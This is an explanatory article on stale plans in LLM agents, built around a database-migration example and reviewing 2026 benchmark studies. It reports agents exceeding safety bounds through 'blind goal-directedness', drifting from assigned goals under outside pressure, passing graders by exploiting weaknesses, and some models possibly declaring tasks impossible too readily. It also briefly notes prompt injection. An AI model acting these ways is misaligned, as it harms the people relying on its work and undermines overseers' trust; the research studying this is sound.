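# Stale plans in LLM agents: detecting failed assumptions and escalating them instead of retrying

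## Plans, assumptions and stale plans

A stale plan is a plan that can no longer succeed as written, because something that must be true for it to work is false. The problem is old in automated planning. It has become a practical concern for systems built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people now give these systems multi-step jobs and leave them to work alone. During a long job, a file can move or a colleague can change a setting, so that instructions written an hour earlier no longer work. Many LLM systems then retry the failed step or move on to the next one as if it had worked.

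### The agent loop

An LLM by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) writes that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any action that ordinary software can perform at the model's request, such as running a command or querying a database.

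In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. Codex sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call request. If it returns a request, Codex runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

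The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the actions, keeps the record and enforces limits. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the term has spread without a single definition. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a four-part test: the system must run the loop, give the model tools that reach something outside it, manage what enters the model's context, and include at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. (An evaluation harness, which runs agents through benchmark tasks and grades them, is something different.) Control matters most for stale plans. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists failure recovery and stopping rules among the harness's functions. A rule such as "if a command fails, run it again up to three times" is therefore often harness code, and the model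 may be unable to change it.

Before each step, the model reads the transcript, the running record of instructions, actions and results. Codex adds to its transcript only at the end. Bolin points out that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next, which lets OpenAI reuse earlier computation. Bolin also notes that when a user changes a permission partway through, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the original text alone. A plan written at the start therefore stays unchanged, and anything that contradicts it appears later in the transcript. Codex replaces earlier text only when the transcript grows too long, compacting it into a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

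Larger jobs involve a coordinator and one or more workers. The coordinator is the agent, program or person that assigns work, owns the overall plan and can change it. A worker is an agent that carries out part of the plan. The worker sees the error message, while the coordinator knows what the step was for. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes how an agent that picks up a stored plan gets it without the observations it was based on.

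### Choosing each step, or planning first

Agents differ in how much they decide in advance. *ReAct* (2022), short for reasoning and acting, set the pattern for agents that decide as they go. It expanded the agent's set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, so the model can also write out thoughts between actions. A thought doesn't change the outside world, but it is added to the transcript, and the model can use it when choosing what to do next.

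The other pattern began outside tool use. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) improved answers to reasoning problems by instructing the model to devise a plan first and then carry it out. Within days LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, applied the idea to tool-using agents. In LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023), a planner writes the list of steps and an executor works through it, handling each step much as a ReAct agent would. LangChain acknowledged a limitation of this design, which was that the system planned once, at the start, and never revisited the plan. The following February, a second LangChain post with the same title, *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024), presented designs that call the large model again to replan.

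Stale plans can affect ReAct agents as well as agents that plan ahead. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, observe that a ReAct agent can adjust its next step as soon as it gets an unexpected result, whereas a simple plan-and-execute agent keeps following its existing plan. But they also warn that a ReAct agent can easily get stuck repeating a failed tool call, and note that a planner able to replan can consider the failure in the context of the whole task.

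Some of the rigidity is deliberate. An agent that fixes its sequence of actions before it reads any web page or email is harder to hijack with instructions hidden in that material, an attack known as prompt injection. Agents that rewrote their plans whenever they read something surprising would lose that protection. They could also use too much computation. *SyncPlan* (2026), which studies teams of LLM-directed players in changing game worlds, finds that blindly following the original plan harms coordination, but that replanning at every step requires too much computation.

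Many working systems now mix the patterns. Codex runs a step-by-step loop and gives the model an `update_plan` tool, so its plan is text that the model can revise during the run if it calls the tool.

### A migration that goes wrong at step 8

Suppose a coordinator gives a worker the following plan for moving a company's customer records to a new database. The plan is serial, meaning each step waits for the one before it.

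1. Back up the old database.
2. Log in to the new database and list its tables and columns.
3. Pause changes to customer records.
4. Copy names and account numbers.
5. Copy postal addresses.
6. Copy order histories.
7. Copy payment terms.
8. Copy telephone numbers into the column `phone`.
9. Copy marketing preferences.
10. Compare the record counts in the two databases.
11. Point the company's website at the new database.
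12. Retire the old database.

After step 4, another team renames `phone` to `contact_phone` without telling the coordinator. Steps 5, 6 and 7 succeed because they don't use that column. At step 8, the database rejects the write because it no longer has a column called `phone`. Every retry will fail with the same error, and the company's records, which were frozen in step 3, stay frozen in the meantime.

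The plan went stale after step 4, but the first visible failure came at step 8. A monitor that checked only for errors would have logged steps 5 to 7 as healthy. The rejection at step 8 was also lucky, because some databases create a missing field on request. In such a database, step 8 would have reported success and written every telephone number to a field that no program reads.

### The definition

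*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a method that takes a task an agent can already do and changes the environment to break something the agent's success depended on.

Singh and colleagues represent a task as a triple $(I, E, G)$, where $I$ is an instruction, $E$ is an environment, and $G$ is a grader, a program that checks the outcome. Each run produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions, and succeeds if $G(\tau, E) = 1$. Each successful trajectory has a set of assumptions $\mathcal{A}(\tau, E)$, the facts about the environment that its success depends on but the instruction does not guarantee. They call a change from $E$ to $E'$ an environmental novelty if it makes one of these assumptions, $\alpha$, false while the objective and the success test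 stay the same. In their example, an agent tries to save a file to the directory `/workspace`, which turns out to be read-only.

An assumption in this sense is a fact about the world, whether or not anyone has thought of it. AGNI sorts assumptions into four dimensions, and the migration has assumptions in all four. The column must exist under the expected name (perception). The worker must have a working command for copying records (control) and a login with permission to write (constraints). The database must respond to a write in the usual way (dynamics).

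A trajectory records a run that has already happened, while a plan concerns steps still to come, so the definition needs a small adjustment. A plan is stale when:

- carried out as written, it would have passed $G$ in the environment $E$ for which its author wrote it;
- the environment is now $E'$, where some assumption $\alpha$ that the remaining steps need is false, so that carrying them out as written fails $G$;
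- $I$ and $G$ have not changed.

In the migration, $\alpha$ is "the table has a column called `phone`", and $G$ requires, among other things, that every customer's telephone number arrive in the new database.

AGNI enforces similar conditions by running code. It starts only from tasks that a solver model has completed at least once, and it keeps an altered version only if the original reference solution now fails and an adapted one passes. Unlike the migration, AGNI's change happens before the run begins, so the agent under test plans from habits formed elsewhere. Its strategy used to work, but its own plan was never right for $E'$. A change in the middle of a run is arguably harder to handle, because the transcript then contains an observation, like the column list from step 2, that was true when the worker made it but no longer is.

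A false assumption doesn't always produce an error message. In one AGNI task, the agent must count the log lines that contain words such as ERROR. The altered environment stores the same logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search runs without an error but finds no matches. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts looked suspicious, repeated the search, and concluded that the words were absent.

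Chen and colleagues define staleness by a plan's inputs instead of its assumptions. For each item $x$ that developers declare relevant to an action, let $F(x)$ be the version the planner used, $C(x)$ the version the executing agent holds, and $H(x)$ the version the item's owner holds now. The plan is stale if the agent's information is up to date, meaning $C(x) = H(x)$ for every item, but $F(x) \neq H(x)$ for at least one. Ordinary software can make this comparison without understanding the plan, but it misses changes in anything the developers didn't declare and treats every change in a declared item as relevant.

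### Neighbouring failures

A transient fault is a failure that may go away if the agent tries the same action again. If step 8 had failed because the database was briefly overloaded, retrying would have been right. Whether a fault counts as transient depends partly on how long the task can wait. A four-hour database outage would delay a weekend migration, but it would make a migration due at noon miss its deadline.

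A single failure doesn't show whether an action failed at random or the environment has changed. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game in which either can happen. Moves fail at random, at a base rate drawn from between 0 and 10 per cent, and every 25 steps the environment can shift and change how reliable actions are. At a steady 10 per cent failure rate, the chance of three independent failures in a row is one in a thousand, so a retry or two also helps test whether something has changed. Models often misread the result. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change while an agent is using its tools, one recurring error is treating a missing identifier as a temporary glitch. The worker at step 8 could make the same mistake.

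If the coordinator had misspelt the column's name, the worker would have met the same error, but the plan would have been wrong from the start rather than stale. Although the worker may not know which happened, the cause affects what to do next. A planner that got one name wrong may have got others wrong, so the whole plan is worth rechecking, whereas a rename casts doubt mainly on the steps that use the column. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent under eight variations of its plan and found that a subpar plan hurt performance more than having no plan.

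A task may still be possible when a plan for it is stale. But if the telephone numbers had vanished from the old database and every backup, the task would be impossible and any plan to deliver them would be stale. Singh and colleagues exclude impossible tasks by requiring each task to have a solution that passes in the altered environment. A worker in the middle of a job seldom knows whether a solution exists, and *STT-Arena* reports that some models mistook signs of an infeasible task for obstacles they could work around.

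Stagnation is behaviour in which the agent stays active without making measurable progress towards its goal. It can occur even when the plan is good, as when a worker rereads the same files for an hour. A plan can also be stale while the agent still appears to make progress. Between steps 5 and 7 of the migration, records keep arriving on schedule although the plan is already bound to fail, so a detector that looks for stagnation can't detect the problem before step 8.

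Goal drift is a change in what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, a worker has drifted if it comes across misspelt addresses at step 5 and spends the afternoon correcting them. When a plan is stale, the goal is unchanged but the steps for reaching it no longer work. Agents often depart from their plans, which is not in itself drift. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examined agents that state a plan and then act step by step on household, web and software tasks, and found that only about 22 to 45 per cent of runs kept the structure of the stated plan. A general habit of following plans exactly therefore does not explain why agents stay on stale ones.

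### Keeping to an instruction, a plan or a belief

Over-adherence means keeping to an instruction or plan after the available evidence shows that it no longer serves the goal. The worker that carries out steps 5 to 7 is following a stale plan, but it is not over-adhering because it has no sign that anything is wrong. The error at step 8 is such a sign, and the worker can then go wrong in several ways.

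The worker may stick to its instruction and consider no column but `phone`, because the coordinator named that one. It may instead stick to the order of the plan and go from step 8 to step 9 without the telephone numbers. Or it may be relying on an outdated belief. It saw `phone` when it listed the columns at step 2, so it still assumes the column exists and treats the error as the anomaly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies a subtle version of this last problem, called implicit conflict, in which a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly contradicting it. Similarly, some agents in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game committed too firmly to early guesses about its hidden rules.

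An agent can update a belief and still keep the plan that rested on it, so Chao and colleagues test separately whether a model detects that a memory is out of date and whether it then acts on the new state. The remedies also differ. The worker can correct a belief by looking at the table again and can revise a plan if the plan is its own, but changing an instruction is up to whoever gave it.

### Three hard cases

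**A false assumption that no remaining step needs.** If the other team renames the column after step 8 instead of after step 4, the coordinator is wrong about the table, but steps 9 to 12 never use the column's name. The plan still succeeds, so by the definition above it is not stale. AGNI applies the same rule when it discards any change that leaves the original solution working. The input-based check of Chen and colleagues would trigger a replan here if the developers had declared the table's layout as an input. Chen and colleagues accept such needless replans because they err on the safe side. This makes some sense, because if the count at step 10 came out wrong and the worker had to repeat step 8, the false assumption would make the plan fail. The false assumption is therefore worth recording even when it requires no action.

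**Some broken steps have an equivalent substitute.** The migration is one example, since step 8 might work if the worker wrote to `contact_phone`. AGNI has two more. In one, the environment blocks `nohup`, the usual command for keeping a server running in the background, but the server starts without it. In the other, a stray character in a script's first line stops the script from running directly, and an agent gets around this by passing the file to `bash`. In each case the original strategy fails, so the plan as written is stale, even though the repair changes only a few characters.

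The more exactly a coordinator specifies a plan, the more ways the plan can go stale. If step 8 had said "copy the telephone numbers into the customer table", the plan would have survived the rename, and only the worker's first way of carrying out the step would have failed. The new name also doesn't prove that the column is equivalent to the old one. The other team may have renamed it because it will now hold only the numbers of customers who have agreed to receive calls. The database would still accept the numbers of customers who haven't agreed.

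Chen and colleagues describe a stored plan to ship an order, which stays in memory after the customer cancels. An agent retrieves both the plan and the cancellation but still ships the goods, and every step succeeds. Under their definition, the plan is stale because the requirement behind it has a newer version. It is not stale under the definition adapted from Singh and colleagues, because that definition holds the objective fixed and here the objective changed.

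Most of the disagreement goes away once we specify whose plan we mean. Suppose the company ordered the migration to save on hosting fees, and halfway through, the old provider cuts its prices below the new one's. The worker's twelve steps would still move the records, so its plan is sound relative to its instruction. But "migrate the records" was also a step in the coordinator's plan to save money, and that plan relied on an assumption that is now false. The step can therefore be stale in the coordinator's plan even if every command the worker runs succeeds. A worker that reads of the price cut and says nothing is over-adhering to its instruction. That doesn't mean the worker should cancel the migration, because it cannot know whether the fees were the only reason for the move.

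## Evidence that agents carry on after an assumption fails

Researchers can measure how much a failed assumption hurts an agent's performance by comparing its success rate on the same job in two environments, one that suits its usual strategy and one with a single assumption broken. A lower success rate doesn't show why the agent failed, since it may have missed the change, noticed it and carried on anyway, or tried something new that also failed. Several studies from 2026 therefore examine the runs themselves as well as the scores.

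### One assumption broken before the run

AGNI, the method Singh and colleagues use to break assumptions, builds such pairs from tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal. Language models do most of the construction. A solver model attempts the original task several times. An analyser model reads the attempts and lists what the solver assumed, such as a particular version of a program. Another model proposes changes that would each break one of those assumptions, edits the environment to match, and writes a new reference solution.

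Besides running the old and new reference solutions, AGNI requires the solver to succeed at least once in the altered environment without being warned of the change. The analyser then checks those runs turn by turn to confirm that the solver encountered the change and adapted to it. AGNI drops the task if the solver passed by exploiting a weakness in the grader.

Singh and colleagues drew their test pairs from three collections of terminal tasks and ran seven models on them in the same harness, five times per task. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, first in the original environment and then in the altered one.

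| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
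| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse in the altered environments on every set. A model's success rate on the original tasks poorly predicted how much worse it did. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by about 5 points in the original environments but trailed it by about 12 in the altered ones. The average loss was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2, where the models' original success rates were also lower. As a share of those rates, the models lost about 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and about 37 per cent on Endless Terminals.

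AGNI took its assumptions from GPT-5.5's runs, so other models might never rely on them. Singh and colleagues checked this and found that, across the three sets, 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of runs touched the changed component and at most 2.7 per cent succeeded by going round it. A bias in GPT-5.5's favour is harder to rule out, because GPT-5.5 also served as the solver, so the sets contain only tasks it can solve after the change. Even so, GPT-5.5 lost 22.5 points on Endless Terminals.

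Each test breaks only one assumption in a fairly short task, and Singh and colleagues caution that the results don't show how agents would handle several changes at once or very long tasks.

### Recognising a change without revising the plan

Agents do much better if they know about the change in advance. Singh and colleagues repeated the Endless Terminals test with the exact change written into the instruction, but with no advice on what to do about it. If $P_{\text{base}}$, $P_{\text{novel}}$ and $P_{\text{disc}}$ are the success rates in the original environment, in the altered one, and in the altered one with the change disclosed, the share of the loss that disclosure recovers is

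$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}.$$

It averaged 71.7 per cent and ranged from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent across models. So most of the loss comes from having to discover the change and react to it partway through, and the rest comes from the difficulty of the altered task. In the migration, disclosure would mean telling the worker before step 1 that the column is now called `contact_phone`. The figure doesn't measure how well a worker would respond to the same news at step 8, after it has settled on a way of working.

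To find where agents fail after an undisclosed change, a judge model based on GPT-5.5 labelled each turn by whether the agent had encountered the change, observed it, recognised it, diagnosed it or revised its strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5 per cent of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in 55.3 per cent and revised its strategy in 47.1 per cent.

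If agents pass through these stages in order, Grok-4.20 recognised that something had changed but never revised its strategy in about a third of its runs, compared with about 3 per cent for GPT-5.5. These figures are the study's closest to a direct measure of over-adherence, but they depend on a judge that graded runs by the model it was built on. Singh and colleagues concede that their checks may not remove every bias of this kind.

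The weaker models, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3, retried failed approaches more often than the stronger models, but on average they took less than one extra turn on the altered tasks. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took between 1.4 and 2.2 extra turns. This suggests that the weaker models tend to retry a broken command and then stop, rather than keep looping.

### Plans that break midway

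*STT-Arena* resembles the migration more closely than AGNI does, because circumstances change after the agent has begun. Its 227 tasks contain triggers, each with a condition $c_\phi$ that depends on the environment's state and on time or place, and an effect $e_\phi$ that changes the state or the available tools as soon as the condition holds.

In one sample task, an agent must send a batch of insulin to a clinic. After the vehicle leaves, an emergency order cuts the clinic's opening hours, and the tool that lists the hours is updated. To recover, the agent has to cancel the delivery, look up the hours again, and send the insulin by a faster vehicle on a direct route. Before a task like this is added to the benchmark, one model writes a plan that assumes nothing will change, and another carries it out to confirm that the change is triggered and the plan fails.

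Agents had up to 50 turns and could ask a simulated user questions. The table shows success rates for some of the models, averaged over three runs. On the 30 impossible tasks, an agent succeeds if it recognises that nothing will work and tells the user.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
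| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.7 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score of any model tested, at 35.39 per cent. Stale plans don't account for all the failures, since some of the tasks would be demanding even if nothing changed while the agent worked. But when the researchers removed the triggers and rewrote the checklists to match, all four models they compared did better, and the ranking of the models changed substantially. Even when a task counted as solved if any one of eight attempts succeeded, the best model scored below 50 per cent.

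The researchers compared successful runs with failed ones and identified three recurring errors. In the most direct form of over-adherence, the agent keeps calling the same tools with similar arguments and never checks what has changed. One agent repeatedly tried to send goods along a route that had closed. Other agents react to the failure but misread its cause. One mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tried to fix the wrong problem.

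An agent can also adapt but still fail because it doesn't check whether the new arrangement meets the goal. One agent successfully reallocated its resources but stopped with part of the demand unmet. The equivalent in the migration would be a worker that writes the telephone numbers to `contact_phone`, confirms that the database accepted them, and never checks what the other team now uses that column for.

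Without the simulated user, every model tested did worse, and agents often fell into loops or repeated failures. The simulated user was passive and drew only on the original request and a profile of the user's needs, so even a limited source of answers seems to help an agent replan.

### Beliefs that outlast a rule

Developers have already replaced many of the models in these tests. OpenAI has followed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with the GPT-6 family, and DeepSeek has followed V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash. Anthropic and xAI have also released successors to Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok-4.20. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes some newer models, but not OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

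This benchmark tests beliefs more than plans. The agent sees batches of cases, each described by several numbers, and chooses one of four responses to each case, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which response is best, and the agent can make up as many cases as it likes to learn the rule. At some point the rule changes without notice. One number stops mattering, another starts to matter in its place, and a third starts to push the answer in the opposite direction. The agent's scores get worse, but it gets no error message.

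Wang and colleagues scale accuracy so that random choices score zero and perfect ones score 100. Over 256 episodes, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9. Six of the eight models had learned the rule well enough that changing it could lower their accuracy. In the first batch after the change, their accuracy fell by 26.9 points on average. By the last two batches, it had partly recovered but was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

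Just before the change, and again at the end, the researchers asked each agent which numbers mattered and in which direction. The two answers were identical in 36.3 per cent of eligible episodes. GPT-6 Luna repeated its answer in 65.6 per cent of its episodes and Qwen3.8-27B in 54.2 per cent. An agent with a poor grasp of the old rule could easily miss the change, so an identical answer doesn't prove stubbornness. Still, these agents gave the same answer despite the evidence of their falling scores.

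Agents found reversals much harder to spot than replacements. In 17.7 per cent of episodes they identified the number that had dropped out and the one that had replaced it but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4.1 per cent. A reversed factor, like a database column that keeps its name but changes meaning, leaves nothing missing, so the old belief still seems to fit.

Requiring agents to run more tests didn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues set a minimum number of test cases for every round, the average rose from 33.9 to 53.8 per episode, but accuracy fell by 2 points. Which cases the agents tested may matter more than how many. Agents that retested cases from before the change tended to describe the change better, though this is a correlation. Most models improved when past cases stayed visible, but old evidence can also mislead an agent. With past cases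 visible, Qwen3.8-27B cut its testing more than any other model and did worse.

The changing rule explains only part of the low scores. When the rule stayed fixed, average accuracy rose by 6.2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing. Some of these models had as much trouble learning the initial rule as they did abandoning it after it changed.

### A delivery that had not arrived

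An agent can hold a false assumption even when nothing in the world has changed. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents run a simulated vending business over a long period. Failures typically began when an agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't.

An agent that has ordered stock plans to wait for the delivery, fill the machine and sell the goods. If it wrongly assumes the delivery has arrived, it tries to fill the machine with goods it doesn't have, and the step fails. The rest of the plan is sound, so a retry is the right response here, provided that the agent first works out what it is waiting for. It needs to check whether the order has come and, if it hasn't, wait and try again later.

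In *Vending-Bench*, agents running on both strong and weak models got stuck in tangential loops or abandoned the vending business they were managing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model in the test, managed the business very well in some runs and failed badly in others. The models generally stagnated well after their memory had filled up, so a full memory was not the direct cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so these results are better evidence of how this failure unfolds than of how often it happens today.

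### When the right answer is to stop

On the impossible tasks in *STT-Arena*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recognised and reported the problem 52.2 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 63.3 per cent of the time. All four models scored lower on the easy tasks, which might suggest that agents are better at reporting that a task is impossible than at replanning.

Some of DeepSeek-V3.2's lead on these 30 impossible tasks may come from a readiness to give up. A model that declared every task impossible would get full marks on them and fail all the others, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15.8 per cent on the hard tasks, well below Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. More worryingly, in nearly half its attempts at the impossible tasks, the best model overall failed either to recognise that the task was impossible or to tell the user.

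*Just Do It!?* (2025) reports a related tendency in agents that operate a computer much as a person does. It calls this tendency blind goal-directedness, which means pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or reliable. All nine frontier models tested on a 90-task benchmark showed it at consistently high rates. Smaller models looked safer only because they were less able to complete the tasks they started.

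The runs showed an "execution-first bias", in which the agent focuses on how to act before considering whether it should, and "request-primacy", in which it treats the user's request as sufficient justification. Sometimes the agent's actions contradicted its own reasoning, as in the runs where Grok-4.20 recognised a change but did not revise its strategy. Prompting the agents to consider the context or reflect on their actions had only a limited effect.

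Blind goal-directedness is broader than over-adherence to a stale instruction, because a request can be unsafe or impossible from the moment the user makes it. The two overlap when evidence against an instruction turns up during the work. For example, a worker might write the telephone numbers to `contact_phone` because the coordinator asked for them, even after reading that some of those customers had refused calls.

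### More reasoning and different training

Letting a model reason more between actions usually helps, but not always. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success on the altered Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent, and its loss relative to the original tasks shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 22.2 to 35.3 per cent. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7 per cent, and fell to 70.8 per cent at high effort. In *STT-Arena*, Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models gained substantially from explicit reasoning, while a Qwen model scored nearly the same with or without it.

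Ordinary training can widen the gap between success on tasks that go as expected and success on altered ones. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 unaltered terminal tasks with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Its success rate rose from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on the original test tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on the altered ones.

They then altered half of the training tasks, keeping the total number the same. Success on altered test tasks reached 27.6 per cent, and success on the original ones barely fell. Training on both the original and altered form of each task gave 29.5 per cent. Training the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised success further, to 37.9 per cent. Extra rewards for particular patterns of labels added at most one percentage point, and one such reward cut success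 to 25.1 per cent.

The gains carried over only weakly to harder tasks. After training on paired tasks, the share of altered TB-Lite tasks solved rose from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

*STT-Arena* collected 2,212 runs to train on and used a language model to edit them so that the agent diagnosed a failure before retrying, looked at the current state again before continuing, and checked the result at the end. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the edited runs scored 25.1 per cent overall, compared with 23.1 per cent for one trained on the unedited runs, and made 15.3 tool calls per task instead of 32.7. The model had scored 10.6 per cent before any of this training, and further reinforcement learning brought it to 27.2 per cent. Much of the improvement came on the impossible tasks, where its score rose from 10.0 to 64.4 per cent. On hard tasks it reached only 14.1 per cent.

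### Agents that leave a sound plan

Agents can follow plans too closely, but they also abandon good ones, so making them follow plans less strictly is not enough. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues studied this in agents that fix bugs, using four models and a standard plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. They also tested settings that removed the plan, dropped or added a phase, changed the order, or repeated the plan during the run.

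They scored each run on the share of phases it included ($PPC$), the share it began in the right order ($POC$), and how far it avoided kinds of work outside the plan ($PPF$), and combined the three as

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}.$$

An agent that finds the code, patches it and immediately submits includes two of the four phases, in the right order, with nothing extra. It scores $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3}$, or about 0.63.

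For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, runs that fixed the bug had followed the plan significantly more closely than runs that didn't. The other two models showed no clear relationship between following the plan and fixing the bug. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs, whose descriptions tended to include the fault's location. It kept closer to the plan on harder bugs, so skipping the test on easy ones looks more like good judgement than neglect.

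Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, yet each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. Much of this was chance, as only 4 to 16 bugs per model remained after repeated runs. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent had followed the plan and written a reproduction test, but the test was wrong. It then repeatedly patched the code and failed the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have seen some of these fixes during training. Even so, the failed runs are a clear case of over-adherence, because the rest of the plan depended on a correct test and the agent kept patching the code when it should have questioned the test.

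Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models. However, none of the settings involved a plan that went stale during the run, and the same reminder might well keep an agent following a plan it should drop. An agent's behaviour also does not always come from the plan it is given. When told to patch the code before writing the test, Devstral-small kept writing the test first.

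Agents also depart from their own plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* counts a run as keeping its plan only if the agent carries out every checkable step in order, with other actions allowed in between. The study's summary range is 22 to 45 per cent, but individual results range from 12.1 per cent for Gemma-4-26B on software tasks to 67.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks. Agents kept longer plans less often. On simulated household tasks, they kept 36.5 to 49.6 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 4.8 to 21.4 per cent of those with six or seven.

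These percentages are rough. The automatic checker agreed only modestly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.31 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the annotators agreed with each other barely better. The measure also doesn't distinguish careless omissions from sensible changes of plan.

Models often did better when the harness carried out the plan's structure. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48.0 per cent of the time when it only had the plan as text. It succeeded 84.0 per cent of the time with a harness that broke the task into subgoals and assigned them in order, 55.6 per cent with one that held it to a fixed list of steps, without replanning, and 63.3 per cent with one that revised the remaining steps as results came in. But on the software tasks, two of the three models did better with the fixed list than with continual revision, so revising a plan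 more often does not always help.

An agent can also drift from its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as cutting emissions, while emails and news stories pushed them towards a competing goal such as profit. An agent's drift score is $\max(0, \phi_b - \phi_e)$, where $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that it invests in line with its goal when left alone, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. When the instructions stated a profit goal without special emphasis, scores over 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so these agents largely gave way to the pressure. With extra tooling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, have since had successors.

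Another test by Arike and colleagues shows how drift and over-adherence can look alike. They told the agent to pursue profit first, as a temporary step, and then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a set size, such as $5 billion. The agent had to check the fund's size with a tool to find out that the first phase was over. The longer that phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from their original goal. Part of the drift score came from inaction, as agents stuck to the earlier stage of the plan and kept high-emission shares that they should have sold.

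## Why agents repeat failed steps and keep failed plans

After the database rejects `phone` at step 8, the worker might issue the same command again for several reasons. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, which now includes the failed command. The transcript may also describe the database incorrectly. The worker may have learned of the rename only after it had settled on an approach. Or its training may have rewarded finishing and never rewarded stopping. These causes would need different remedies. The most direct measurements are of copying, though they come from very small models, and the argument from training is mostly untested.

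### The failed call as something to copy

A harness usually adds a failed call and its error message to the transcript so that the model can learn from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this makes the model less likely to write the same call again. Let $P_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the model writes the failing call when it has read only the transcript from before the attempt, and $P_{\text{failed}}$ the probability that it writes the same call once the harness has added the call and its error message. The corrective gain is

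$$G = \log P_{\text{before}} - \log P_{\text{failed}}.$$

If $G$ is positive, the record of the failure discourages a repeat. If it is negative, the record encourages one.

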